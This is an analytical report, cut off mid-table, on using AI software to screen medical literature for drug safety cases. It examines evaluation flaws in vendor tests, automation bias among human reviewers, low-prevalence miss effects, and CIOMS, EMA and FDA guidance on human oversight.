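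GSK adopted the software partly because of the trial. In February 2023, Painter, Kassekert and Bate cited the poster in *An industry perspective on the use of machine learning* as an example of language software already in routine use for screening. All three worked for GSK, and two of them had co-written the poster. They also warned that marketing messages can be difficult to separate from demonstrable benefits, and expected people to have to process case reports manually for the foreseeable future.

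The 2021 software only ranked the articles, so it could not lose a valid report as long as people read the whole list. Clarivate suggests that once the software has a record of performance alongside human reviewers, companies could discard the lowest-ranked articles automatically and send the highest-ranked ones straight to case processing.

### Moving away from reading every article

Glaser and colleagues also want to move away, over time, from having people review every article. They call for better summaries and appropriate human oversight, but do not specify which articles people would stop reading. The risk depends heavily on that choice.

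GSK would save far more reading if it stopped screening the articles that the model rejects than if it stopped screening those it flags. Staff who process cases would still see the flagged articles and could reject the false alarms, but nobody would see the relevant articles that the model wrongly rejected. The test can't rule out a miss rate of 14% for adverse events or 41% for pregnancy information. The larger saving therefore depends on recall, which the test measured less precisely than specificity.

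GSK could probably collect better evidence quickly. Clarivate estimates that about 5% of literature search results contain a valid ICSR. At 2,000 abstracts a day, that would be about 100 valid reports, enough to reach 299 in three days. GSK's reviewers already decide which abstracts contain a valid report, so the company could run the model on the same abstracts without showing the reviewers its answers, much as AstraZeneca did. Pregnancy cases would take longer to collect if they are as uncommon in GSK's daily work as they were in the test. Until then, GSK could let the model screen for adverse events while people still checked every abstract for pregnancy information, but this would save them little reading.

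## Evidence Prime's test with a reviewer accepting or rejecting suggestions

GSK compared its model's answers with those of a specialist who had already assessed the articles by hand. In daily work, a reviewer may well see the software's suggestion first and then accept or reject it. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues tested that arrangement in *HUMAN-IN-THE-LOOP AI-ASSISTED FULL TEXT REVIEW FOR SAFETY EVIDENCE IDENTIFICATION*, a conference abstract from November 2026. They reported a sensitivity (recall) of 98.77%, a specificity of 98.22%, a precision of 96.41% and an accuracy of 97.87%. These figures measure how often the reviewer agreed with the software, which could be quite different from how often the software was right.

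All four authors work for Evidence Prime, the Krakow company that makes the software, Laser AI. In the slides *Automation of Literature Reviews*, Nowak (2026) declares a potential conflict of interest because he is the company's chief technology officer.

### What the reviewer did

The team chose five drugs from different areas of medicine: metronidazole, semaglutide, amiodarone, isotretinoin and pembrolizumab. For each drug, they randomly selected about 100 publications from PubMed and gave the software the full text. The software could therefore find side effects that the abstract left out, which avoided a problem that Bayer's classifier had.

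For each article, the software answered a series of screening questions, explained its answers, highlighted the supporting passages and linked them to the source text. It then combined the answers into a suggested decision. One experienced reviewer accepted or rejected each suggestion before it took effect, an arrangement known as human-in-the-loop. The reviewer disagreed with 0% to 2% of the software's answers, depending on the question.

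The abstract gives no counts, but three of the four percentages fit this table:

| Reconstructed counts | Reviewer decided "relevant" | Reviewer decided "not relevant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software suggested "relevant" | 161 | 6 | 167 |
| Software suggested "not relevant" | 2 | 331 | 333 |
| Total | 163 | 337 | 500 |

About a third of the articles were relevant, a far larger share than in most drug safety searches. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision in the hypothetical collection of 10,000 articles would be about 53%.

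### An accuracy figure that does not fit

In the reconstructed table, the reviewer and the software agree on 492 of 500 articles, an accuracy of 98.4%. The published figure is 97.87%, which is impossible if all four percentages come from one pooled table, because:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. It has to lie between them, in this case between 98.22% and 98.77%.

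Averaging across drugs could explain the discrepancy. In a hypothetical example, two drugs have 100 articles each. For the first, 80 articles are relevant, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 100%. For the second, 20 are relevant, and the software has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The software classifies 96 articles correctly for each drug, so average accuracy is 96%, even though average sensitivity and average specificity are both 97.5%.

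Alternatively, the software may have left some articles undecided, and the team may have counted them only in the accuracy figure. The abstract doesn't include enough detail to tell. The gap is about three articles in 500, so it matters little for the result, but it makes the reconstructed counts less certain.

### Agreement counted as accuracy

The more serious problem is that Nowak and colleagues used the reviewer's decisions as the reference standard, although the reviewer made them after seeing the software's suggestions. If the software suggests discarding an article that describes a liver injury on its ninth page, the test records a miss only if the reviewer notices the injury and rejects the suggestion. Otherwise, it records a correct exclusion. The software would have scored 100% on every measure if the reviewer had accepted all 500 suggestions without reading anything.

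The two misses in the reconstructed table are therefore only the ones that the reviewer caught. The real number depends on how good the reviewer was at catching them. These illustrative figures assume that the reviewer was right about every article the software flagged:

| Share of the software's misses that the reviewer caught | Software's actual misses | Software's actual recall | Recall of reviewer and software together |
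|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 98.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 10 | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 20 | 89.0% | 90.1% |

All four rows would produce the published sensitivity of 98.77%. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval (about 96% to almost 100%) but would not show which row is closest to the truth.

The test also counted a correct suggestion as a mistake by the software if the reviewer overruled it. But the reviewer seems to have overruled only about eight suggestions, so this can't have lowered the scores by much. The number of overruled suggestions doesn't limit how many wrong ones the reviewer could have accepted.

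The highlighted passages probably help reviewers catch false alarms more than misses. When the software suggests that an article is relevant, the reviewer can read the highlighted passage to check whether it describes an adverse event. If the software finds no adverse event, the reviewer has to read the whole article to be sure, because no single passage can prove that there is none. A reviewer with hundreds of articles to screen may not do that, especially if the software has been right about nearly all the previous ones. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, give some reason to expect this.

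### How far suggestions can shift the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a score can be inflated when the reference labels come from people who saw a model's suggestions. They asked crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

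GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against reference labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the change in reference labels.

The effect is probably smaller for an experienced reviewer who is looking for adverse events, because the crowdworkers were not specialists and the themes they had to identify were open to interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may respond differently. Still, their experiment suggests that adding reviewers would not solve Evidence Prime's problem if they all saw the same suggestions. All five people chose the same label for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked without seeing them, and for 38% when the interface highlighted them. Much of the agreement therefore came from the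 software, which makes it weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable.

Evidence Prime has also tested Laser AI against decisions that people made without it. *EVALUATING FULLY AUTOMATED FULL-TEXT SCREENING FOR HTA SYSTEMATIC REVIEWS*, by Nowak, Sadowska and colleagues, used five systematic reviews published in 2018 by Cochrane, an international network of health researchers. The software identified 135 of the 138 studies that the Cochrane teams had included, a sensitivity of 97.8%. It also accepted 15 of the 66 they had excluded, so its specificity was 77%. Accuracy was 91.2% overall but ranged from 47.4% to 100% across the reviews.

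The specificity is much lower than the 98.22% in the drug safety test. The independent reference standard may be one reason, but the task was also different, and the software used criteria copied from the published reviews without the expert refinement that the drug safety questions had received. The Cochrane sensitivity may be too high, because the team left out seven included studies that did not seem to meet the published criteria. If the software had rejected all seven, counting them would lower sensitivity to 93%.

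### One article, six patients

Even when a reviewer correctly accepts an article as relevant, the software may miss most of the patients in it. In May 2026, Nowak and colleagues tested a related task, identifying the suspected drugs in an article as a first step towards extracting complete case reports. Experienced reviewers had tagged the drugs in 71 publications. The software reached an F1 score of 80% on the 50 publications kept for the final test.

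Articles describing several patients accounted for 82% of the software's failures, where it did not capture every combination of patient and drug. It also merged drugs given together, returning "ipilimumab/nivolumab" as a single entry, and left out suspected drugs when the article only implied that they had caused the adverse event. An F1 score of 80% could mean a recall of 69% or of 95%, depending on precision.

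These failures matter because each ICSR covers one patient, so an article about six patients can require six of them.

Suppose an article describes six patients who developed hepatitis after taking the same antibiotic. The software flags the article, so article-level recall is 100%. It then extracts the two patients the article describes at length but misses the four who appear only in a table. Case-level recall, the share of reportable patients that the process finds, is 33%.

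Article-level and case-level recall can also differ when the software misses a whole article. If one of ten relevant articles describes six patients and the other nine describe one each, missing the six-patient article leaves article-level recall at 90% but reduces case-level recall to 60% (9 of 15 cases). The reviewer would also lose six similar reactions, which together might have been enough to suggest a safety signal.

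If the software leaves a patient off its list, the omission does little harm when someone reads every flagged article in full and writes the reports from scratch, but more when staff start from the list and check only the patients on it. A test should therefore count cases as well as articles if the software will fill in any part of the report.

### A test that separates help from agreement

The November abstract concludes that the software enabled "efficient validation" and was useful in practice. It reports no working times, no comparison with a reviewer working alone, and no result for usability, which it lists as an outcome.

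A fair test would start with a reference standard that the software has not influenced. At least two specialists would read each full text without seeing the suggestions, and a third would settle their disagreements. The CIOMS report *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* recommends that the people labelling a test set preferably be blinded to the model. Labellers can still use the software to catch their own oversights if they record their decisions first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling study, annotators saw a model's answers only after making their initial judgements. The model found some examples they had overlooked, including an Italian remark that implied the speaker was vegetarian.

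Other reviewers would then screen the articles, each seeing suggestions for a randomly assigned subset. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, describes such a design. Each reader examines half the images with the software and half without, then swaps after at least four weeks, when memories of the images should have faded. The readers tested should not include anyone who set the reference standard. A literature test would likewise need several reviewers, because a single one might be unusually careful or trusting.

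Evidence Prime's test could have produced the same 98.77% whether the suggestions led reviewers to find more relevant articles or fewer. Suppose 200 of the articles are relevant and reviewers find 180 of them without suggestions. If they find 190 with suggestions, the software has helped, however often they agreed with it. If they find only 175 but finish in half the time, the company has saved labour but missed five more relevant articles.

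FDA also describes a sequential design, in which readers decide alone and then see the software's output. This records their independent decision, but it can't measure how much time suggestions would save someone who sees them from the start. Readers may also take less care over the first decision if they know they will see the software's output afterward.

Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) showed in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial, that timing the work is straightforward. Five experienced reviewers in Japan extracted information from articles about mpox, sometimes with a summary from a language model and sometimes without. A web form recorded their times, and a specialist scored the answers without knowing which had involved the model. They averaged 27.5 minutes with the summaries and 34.5 without. After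 adjustment for differences between reviewers and articles, the summaries saved 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. The trial included only 20 completed tasks, so a drug safety test would need many more.

To measure how well reviewers catch the software's misses, testers would deliberately change its suggestion for some relevant articles to "not relevant". Good software makes too few misses on its own to measure this precisely. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted misses, their catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. CIOMS suggests a similar method for training, in which staff practise on simulated false positives. For drug safety, planted misses would be more informative than planted false positives, because misses are the more serious error.

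Planting too many errors would make the test unrealistic, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes check more carefully than they would at work. Spreading 50 errors over 5,000 articles would be more realistic than putting them all in 500, but it would take ten times as much reading.

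## How people perform when checking software that is usually right

In December 2025, the CIOMS expert group wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* that drug safety had limited experience with studies that test people and AI as a team. Such studies are hard to design, partly because experts' decisions can't be the reference standard if the team is meant to outperform the experts.

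None of the studies described here measured how often a literature screener notices that software has wrongly rejected an article. Evidence Prime's reviewer accepted at least 98% of the software's answers, but that could reflect good software or poor checking. Most of the evidence on how well people check software therefore comes from other fields, mainly laboratory search tasks, breast screening and medical diagnosis.

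### How the two recalls combine

Suppose that software finds 99% of relevant articles, and that a reviewer recognises 95% of the relevant articles they read. Under filtering, where the reviewer sees only what the software flags, the recalls multiply:

0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94

In parallel screening, where both screen every article and the company keeps any article that either marks as relevant, the misses multiply:

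0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

Combined recall is then 99.95%. In ten collections like the invented one, each with 200 relevant articles, parallel screening would miss one relevant article, but the reviewer would have to read all 10,000 articles in each collection.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an article because the software missed it. This assumption matters very little for filtering, because combined recall would be between 94% and 95% however much the misses overlapped. It matters a lot for parallel screening, where adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer finds at least one of the two relevant articles, out of 200, that the software misses. If the reviewer misses half of such articles instead of 5%, the company loses ten times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. If the reviewer misses all of them, parallel screening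 finds no more than the software alone.

The reviewer's errors are not independent of the software's if the same articles are hard for both. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people looked for the letter T among Ls and saw every display twice. They missed a T both times in 17.8% of displays with one clear T and one faint one, compared with 4.8% of displays with two clear Ts. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) used a similar task and found that most misses were due to chance, so a second look would often have corrected them (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*).

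These experiments compared people with themselves, not with a program. Still, they suggest that a second reading helps most when the reader has overlooked clear evidence. It may help less when an abstract barely hints at an adverse event, which is more like the faint T.

Independence also fails when the reviewer sees the software's answer before deciding. The reviewer then has one recall for articles the software got right and another for those it got wrong:

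combined recall = software's recall × share of correct suggestions accepted + (1 − software's recall) × share of misses caught

If the reviewer accepts 97% of the correct "relevant" suggestions but catches only 20% of the software's misses, combined recall is about 96%, slightly better than the reviewer's 95% without software. Suggestions can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching the software's misses, which is the one task the company needs a checker for.

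### Why rare errors are easy to miss

When software makes fewer mistakes, a checker has to read more articles to find one. In the illustration of Biologit's filter, the software set aside 5,392 articles, two of which were relevant. That is about one in 2,700, compared with one in 50 in the original collection.

The CIOMS group warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It cites *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008), which reports four experiments with simple images. In difficult searches, people seemed to miss rare targets because they stopped looking too early. In easy searches, where the target stood out, they seemed to see it but give the wrong response. Making people wait before answering helped only in the easy searches.

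Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, credit Jeremy Wolfe's research group with the first experiments on this effect in visual search. In one, volunteers looked for tools in images of overlapping, see-through objects, like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that was not there.

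People seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears, as well as to how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a literature reviewer who regularly finds reports of rashes could still overlook a reaction that comes up once a year.

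Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

However, the effect does not appear in every experiment. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays contained a target. The 106 participants who learned after each display whether they had been right missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Among the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing something and become less strict about what counts as a target.

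Literature screeners seldom learn what they have missed, so they are more like the group without feedback. But they know from experience that most articles are irrelevant, and 20% is far higher than one in 2,700. Reading an abstract also takes longer than scanning an image for a letter, and professionals have more reason to concentrate than student volunteers. The laboratory miss rates are therefore a reason to measure how well reviewers check rejected articles, but they can't be used to predict it.

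### What happens when the software is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments on automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

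| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the software's suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert, but not how often this happens at work.

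Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an earlier study of 223 health professionals working on simulated cases. They were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without help. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

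*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) names both a benefit and a harm in its title. An experiment on image searches, reported in Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, shows how the two can occur together. Half of 47 untrained observers used software that marked 75% of the targets. They found 97% of the marked targets, while observers without software found 81% of all targets. But the software users missed more of the unmarked targets than the other observers did. By the formula for combined recall, they would still have found more targets overall if they found at least a third of the unmarked ones. A literature team that measured only overall recall could fail to notice that its reviewers were missing more of the relevant articles the software had not flagged.

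Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern when cancers were rare. Participants missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but they missed a large proportion of cancers when it was wrong.

Those programs drew marks on the image, which could have pulled people's eyes away from the rest of it. Literature software is more likely to display a label such as "not relevant" next to the text. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a more similar design, with a written message beside the mammogram. Changing the message affected how well people detected cancer, so the wording of labels in literature software may deserve testing too.

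### Studies in which assistance helped

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports the closest result to drug safety work. Across 16 medical specialties, pharmacists detected serious harm 1.5 times as well with a language model as they did alone.

The benefits vary among physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access to it must have ignored or failed to obtain much of its good advice.

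*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In 2025, Goh and colleagues found that physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested AI as either a first or a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either trial. Adding a person may therefore improve accuracy less than companies assume, though someone still has to take responsibility for the decision.

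The most reassuring figures come from a crossover trial in which lung pathology specialists examined tissue samples with and without AI, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). AI assistance improved overall accuracy, and the AI's wrong answers led specialists into a new error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so its wrong answers misled them about 10% of the time. This is still far better than the result of the mammogram experiment. The 10% is more useful to a safety department than the 0.2%, which would be low for any accurate software, even if people checked it carelessly.

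Few studies cover ordinary clinical work. One exception, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, was a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the assessment, but it does not show whether they noticed its mistakes.

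People can also trust software too little. Ball, Talal and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, describe how the FDA's safety reviewers accepted a program that finds duplicate reports but not one that judges whether a drug caused a reaction. A reviewer can easily confirm a suggested duplicate by comparing the two reports. Causation is much harder to check, and people disagree about it. Three FDA assessors gave the same answer for only 61% of reports, even with just two categories to choose from. In literature screening, reviewers lose relevant articles when they distrust the software and reject its correct suggestions, as well as when they trust it and accept its misses.

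### Errors that never reach a person

A company can reduce checking by having people review only the outputs that automatic tests mark as doubtful. In *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (2025), Hakim, Painter and colleagues built such tests for a language model that turned Japanese individual case safety reports into English narratives. GSK paid for the study and employed seven of its nine authors.

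Drug safety experts evaluated 210 of the translations and judged only 35% to be clinically accurate. About 60% contained a wrong drug name or other wrong information about a drug. The model was small and is now old, so current ones should translate much better. The tests are of more lasting interest:

- Before translation, one test measures how much a document differs from earlier case reports. It can set aside documents that are probably not case reports at all, such as encyclopaedia articles.
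- Another compares drug names in the original and the translation, using a dictionary. If a name appears in only one of them, the system sends the case for correction, by a person if necessary.
- The last calculates how uncertain the model was about each word and highlights the most doubtful passages for a reviewer.

The drug-name test caught every invented drug name in a random sample of 20 cases. That is encouraging, but the number of invented names matters more than the number of cases for judging how reliable the result is. If the sample contained 20 invented names, catching them all would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%, by the exact formula used for GSK's literature test. If it contained only five, the true rate could be as low as 48%.

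The test is also known to miss some misspelled drug names, because it matches names to a dictionary and does not recognise slight misspellings. If the translation spells a name correctly in one sentence and misspells it in another, the correct spelling matches the original and the test does not flag the error.

Surprisingly, the uncertainty score tended to be higher for translations that the experts judged more accurate. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. A company that used the score to choose which translations people check would then send them many good ones and let bad ones through unchecked.

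Reviewers cannot correct an error in a translation they never see, however careful they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations contain a serious error, the automatic tests catch 80 of them, and reviewers correct 95% of those 80. They correct 76, which leaves 24 serious errors, 20 of them in translations that nobody checked. Even perfect reviewers would correct only four more. As in filtering, the automatic step limits how many errors reviewers can correct, so the company has to examine a sample of the translations that passed every test.

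Hakim and colleagues give another reason to use automatic tests, even when a person will read everything. A reviewer who corrects an invented detail may later remember it as true, so Hakim and colleagues prefer to remove such errors before anyone sees them.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Planting known errors among the articles has the best experimental support as a way to keep checkers alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. At some point in the search, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback on their answers, which improved their detection of the real targets. In a later, harder version, detection rose from 68% to 76% without a significant increase in false alarms. Airports similarly project images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, though mainly to train and monitor screeners.

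However, when people had to look for both a T and an O but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding the O. Eye tracking indicated that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. In literature screening, planted misses would have to resemble the software's real misses, but a company knows only the ones it has already found.

The first experiment also used a high proportion of planted targets. Adding 50 displays with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% among the 5,392 articles that Biologit's filter rejected in the illustration would take about 1,800 planted articles. Planting a few dozen would be practical and could measure reviewers' performance, but there is little evidence that so few would improve it.

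Another remedy is a blind second reading, in which the reviewer doesn't know the software's answer. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. But in the study that found no reduction, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the two people worked together, so they were not blind to each other's judgments. The trial of abstract screening described earlier is more relevant, and it found that pairs missed far fewer relevant studies than single screeners did.

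Reviewers could be given some of the rejected articles in their normal pile, without labels, so that they could not treat them as already dismissed. This would take less work than rereading every rejected article, but such a small sample would seldom include a relevant article that the software had wrongly rejected.

The nearest evidence on whether it helps to show reviewers the source passage behind each answer comes from research on explanations of medical advice, and it is discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more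 when its answers are harder to verify. A quotation from the article is easier to verify than an argument, so it may work better than these explanations. Like Evidence Prime's highlights, though, it would mostly help with articles the software flagged.

Warning people about the software's mistakes takes fewer resources, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* provides some support for doing so. A mild statement of the software's drawbacks had no effect on people searching mammograms, but a stronger warning reduced over-reliance while keeping the benefits of correct prompts. The experiment does not establish whether a warning would still work after months of nearly perfect suggestions.

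No study appears to have directly tested limits on how many articles a reviewer may check in a day. If Dewis and colleagues are right about wandering attention, shorter sessions should help. Other ways of changing the pace have done poorly in the laboratory. When Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) divided each search into smaller parts in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, people still missed rare targets. Forced delays did not help with difficult searches either, so requiring reviewers to spend at least a minute on each article might slow them down without making them read more carefully. A company could test a daily limit by comparing how many planted misses its reviewers catch early and late in a session.

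## What regulators and international guidance ask of human oversight

When a company uses software to discard articles, European and American regulators leave the company to decide how many of those articles a person should still read, but hold it responsible for the result. The most detailed advice on how to decide is in *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, which a CIOMS expert group published on 4 December 2025.

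The CIOMS report is guidance, not law. CIOMS, a non-governmental organisation that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949, can't inspect or fine anyone. The report gives its authors' own views and does not commit the regulators and companies they work for. In a presentation for EMA, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, Durand (2025) described the draft as a broad framework and "not a detailed technical guide".

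### Oversight in proportion to risk

CIOMS's main advice is to match human oversight to the risk. The risk depends largely on how much harm a wrong output could do and whether a person checks the output before anyone relies on it. CIOMS describes an FDA method as one way to assess this risk. The method rates a model on "decision consequence", which is how serious a wrong decision would be, and "model influence", which is how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence.

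Model influence is small when software only ranks articles and large when it discards articles before anyone reads them, so two companies using the same classifier might need very different oversight.

The consequences of a wrong decision vary with the product. CIOMS contrasts missing a duplicate report, which has little or no effect on patients, with detecting a very serious signal late when huge numbers of people are taking the medicine. It also considers the use of a novel substance high-risk. A company could therefore reasonably have people read every article about a newly launched vaccine but use software to filter the literature on a painkiller sold for fifty years.

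### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS takes its terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, as in Evidence Prime's test, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, the software decides and a person monitors it, for example by checking samples. With a human in command, a person decides whether and how to use the system, and can override it or stop using it.

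A literature filter usually mixes these arrangements. Reviewers are in the loop for the flagged articles because they accept or reject each one. They are at most on the loop for the discarded articles, and only if somebody samples them. The manager who approved the threshold and can switch the filter off is in command. A supplier could truthfully advertise such a product as "human-in-the-loop" even if more than half of the articles went unread.

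CIOMS considers some human oversight necessary in every case. If nobody is in or on the loop in some part of the process, the company should justify this with a risk assessment and take steps to reduce the risk. This seems to apply to a filter if nobody samples the articles it discards, even though people read everything it flags.

### What EMA expects of companies

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) gives companies more freedom in pharmacovigilance than in clinical trials. A company may let a model keep learning from new data in pharmacovigilance, but not in a late-stage trial. The marketing authorisation holder remains responsible for validating the model, monitoring it, documenting its performance and including it in the company's pharmacovigilance system, even if the software comes from a supplier.

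EMA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* describes the paper as a statement of the agency's "current thinking", and the paper is not binding in itself. Some of its technical advice would still be demanding for a company testing a literature filter. For example, if a model fails its final test, the company may not reuse the test set after improving the model and needs a completely new one. For the test with 299 relevant articles described earlier, that would mean labelling about 15,000 more articles.

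EMA also recommends setting thresholds for acceptable performance in advance, but its advice on which measures to use is less suitable for literature screening. It prefers measures that are insensitive to an imbalance between the classes, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

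In the invented collection of 10,000 articles, Biologit's filter would miss two relevant articles and have an MCC of 0.15. Bayer's balanced model would miss 32 but have an MCC of 0.24, because it raises far fewer false alarms. Like F1, the MCC doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A company that chose between the two filters by MCC would therefore pick Bayer's, which misses 16 times as many relevant articles.

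### The FDA's position

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA agreed on ten principles for using AI to produce evidence about medicines, including those already on sale. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to risk, scheduled monitoring, and tests of the complete system, including how people and AI interact. By that standard, a company would need to test its reviewers working with the software, even if the supplier had already measured the software's recall on its own. The principles are voluntary, although Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) suggests that they may shape later rules.

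The method based on decision consequence and model influence comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which a government database still listed as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The draft is non-binding and concerns AI that produces information to support decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, but a company can still use its method to assess a literature filter. Whether or not it uses AI, the company has the usual legal duty to report cases.

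The FDA has been much stricter about manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a warning letter telling a drug manufacturer that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The letter applied manufacturing law, and the FDA does not appear to have said anything comparable about literature screening. If it applied the same rule there, a person would have to clear every article the AI rejected, and filtering would save very little reading.

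### Whether the EU AI Act treats screening as high-risk

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight, activity logs and detailed documentation. Affecting patient safety does not automatically put literature screening in that category, and a program that sorts journal articles for a safety department does not diagnose or treat anyone. CIOMS gives AI-based medical devices and staff recruitment software as examples of high-risk systems.

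Lawyers who have written about the Act expect it to have a limited effect on the industry. Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou (2024), in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI*, write that the Act regulates only a small subset of the AI systems used in the life sciences. Simmons & Simmons (2026), in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, expect most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle to fall outside the high-risk requirements. These general statements do not settle how the Act applies to literature screening, and CIOMS advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice where appropriate.

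A company can have duties under the Act even if its system is not high-risk. When CIOMS wrote its report, these included ensuring that staff who operate AI systems know enough about them.

### Sampling the discarded articles

EMA suggests that companies monitor a model by routinely taking samples for people to classify. For a literature filter, the most useful sample comes from the articles it discards, because reviewers already see all the ones it flags.

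In the illustration of Biologit's filter, the software flags 198 of the 200 relevant articles and discards 5,392 articles. Suppose that a reviewer reads a random 300 of those and finds nothing relevant. By the 3 ÷ n shortcut described earlier, up to 1% of the discarded articles could still be relevant at 95% confidence. That would be about 54 articles:

lowest plausible recall = 198 ÷ (198 + 54) = 79%

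The sample therefore can't rule out that the filter loses one relevant article in five.

To support a recall of 95%, the company can allow at most ten misses, so the sample has to rule out 11. If 11 of the discarded articles are relevant and the reviewer reads a share f of the pile, the chance of finding none is about (1 − f)^11. This falls to 5% when f is about 24%, or roughly 1,300 articles. The same calculation gives the other illustrative figures here:

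| Discarded articles read, none relevant | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible recall | Reading saved, including the sample |
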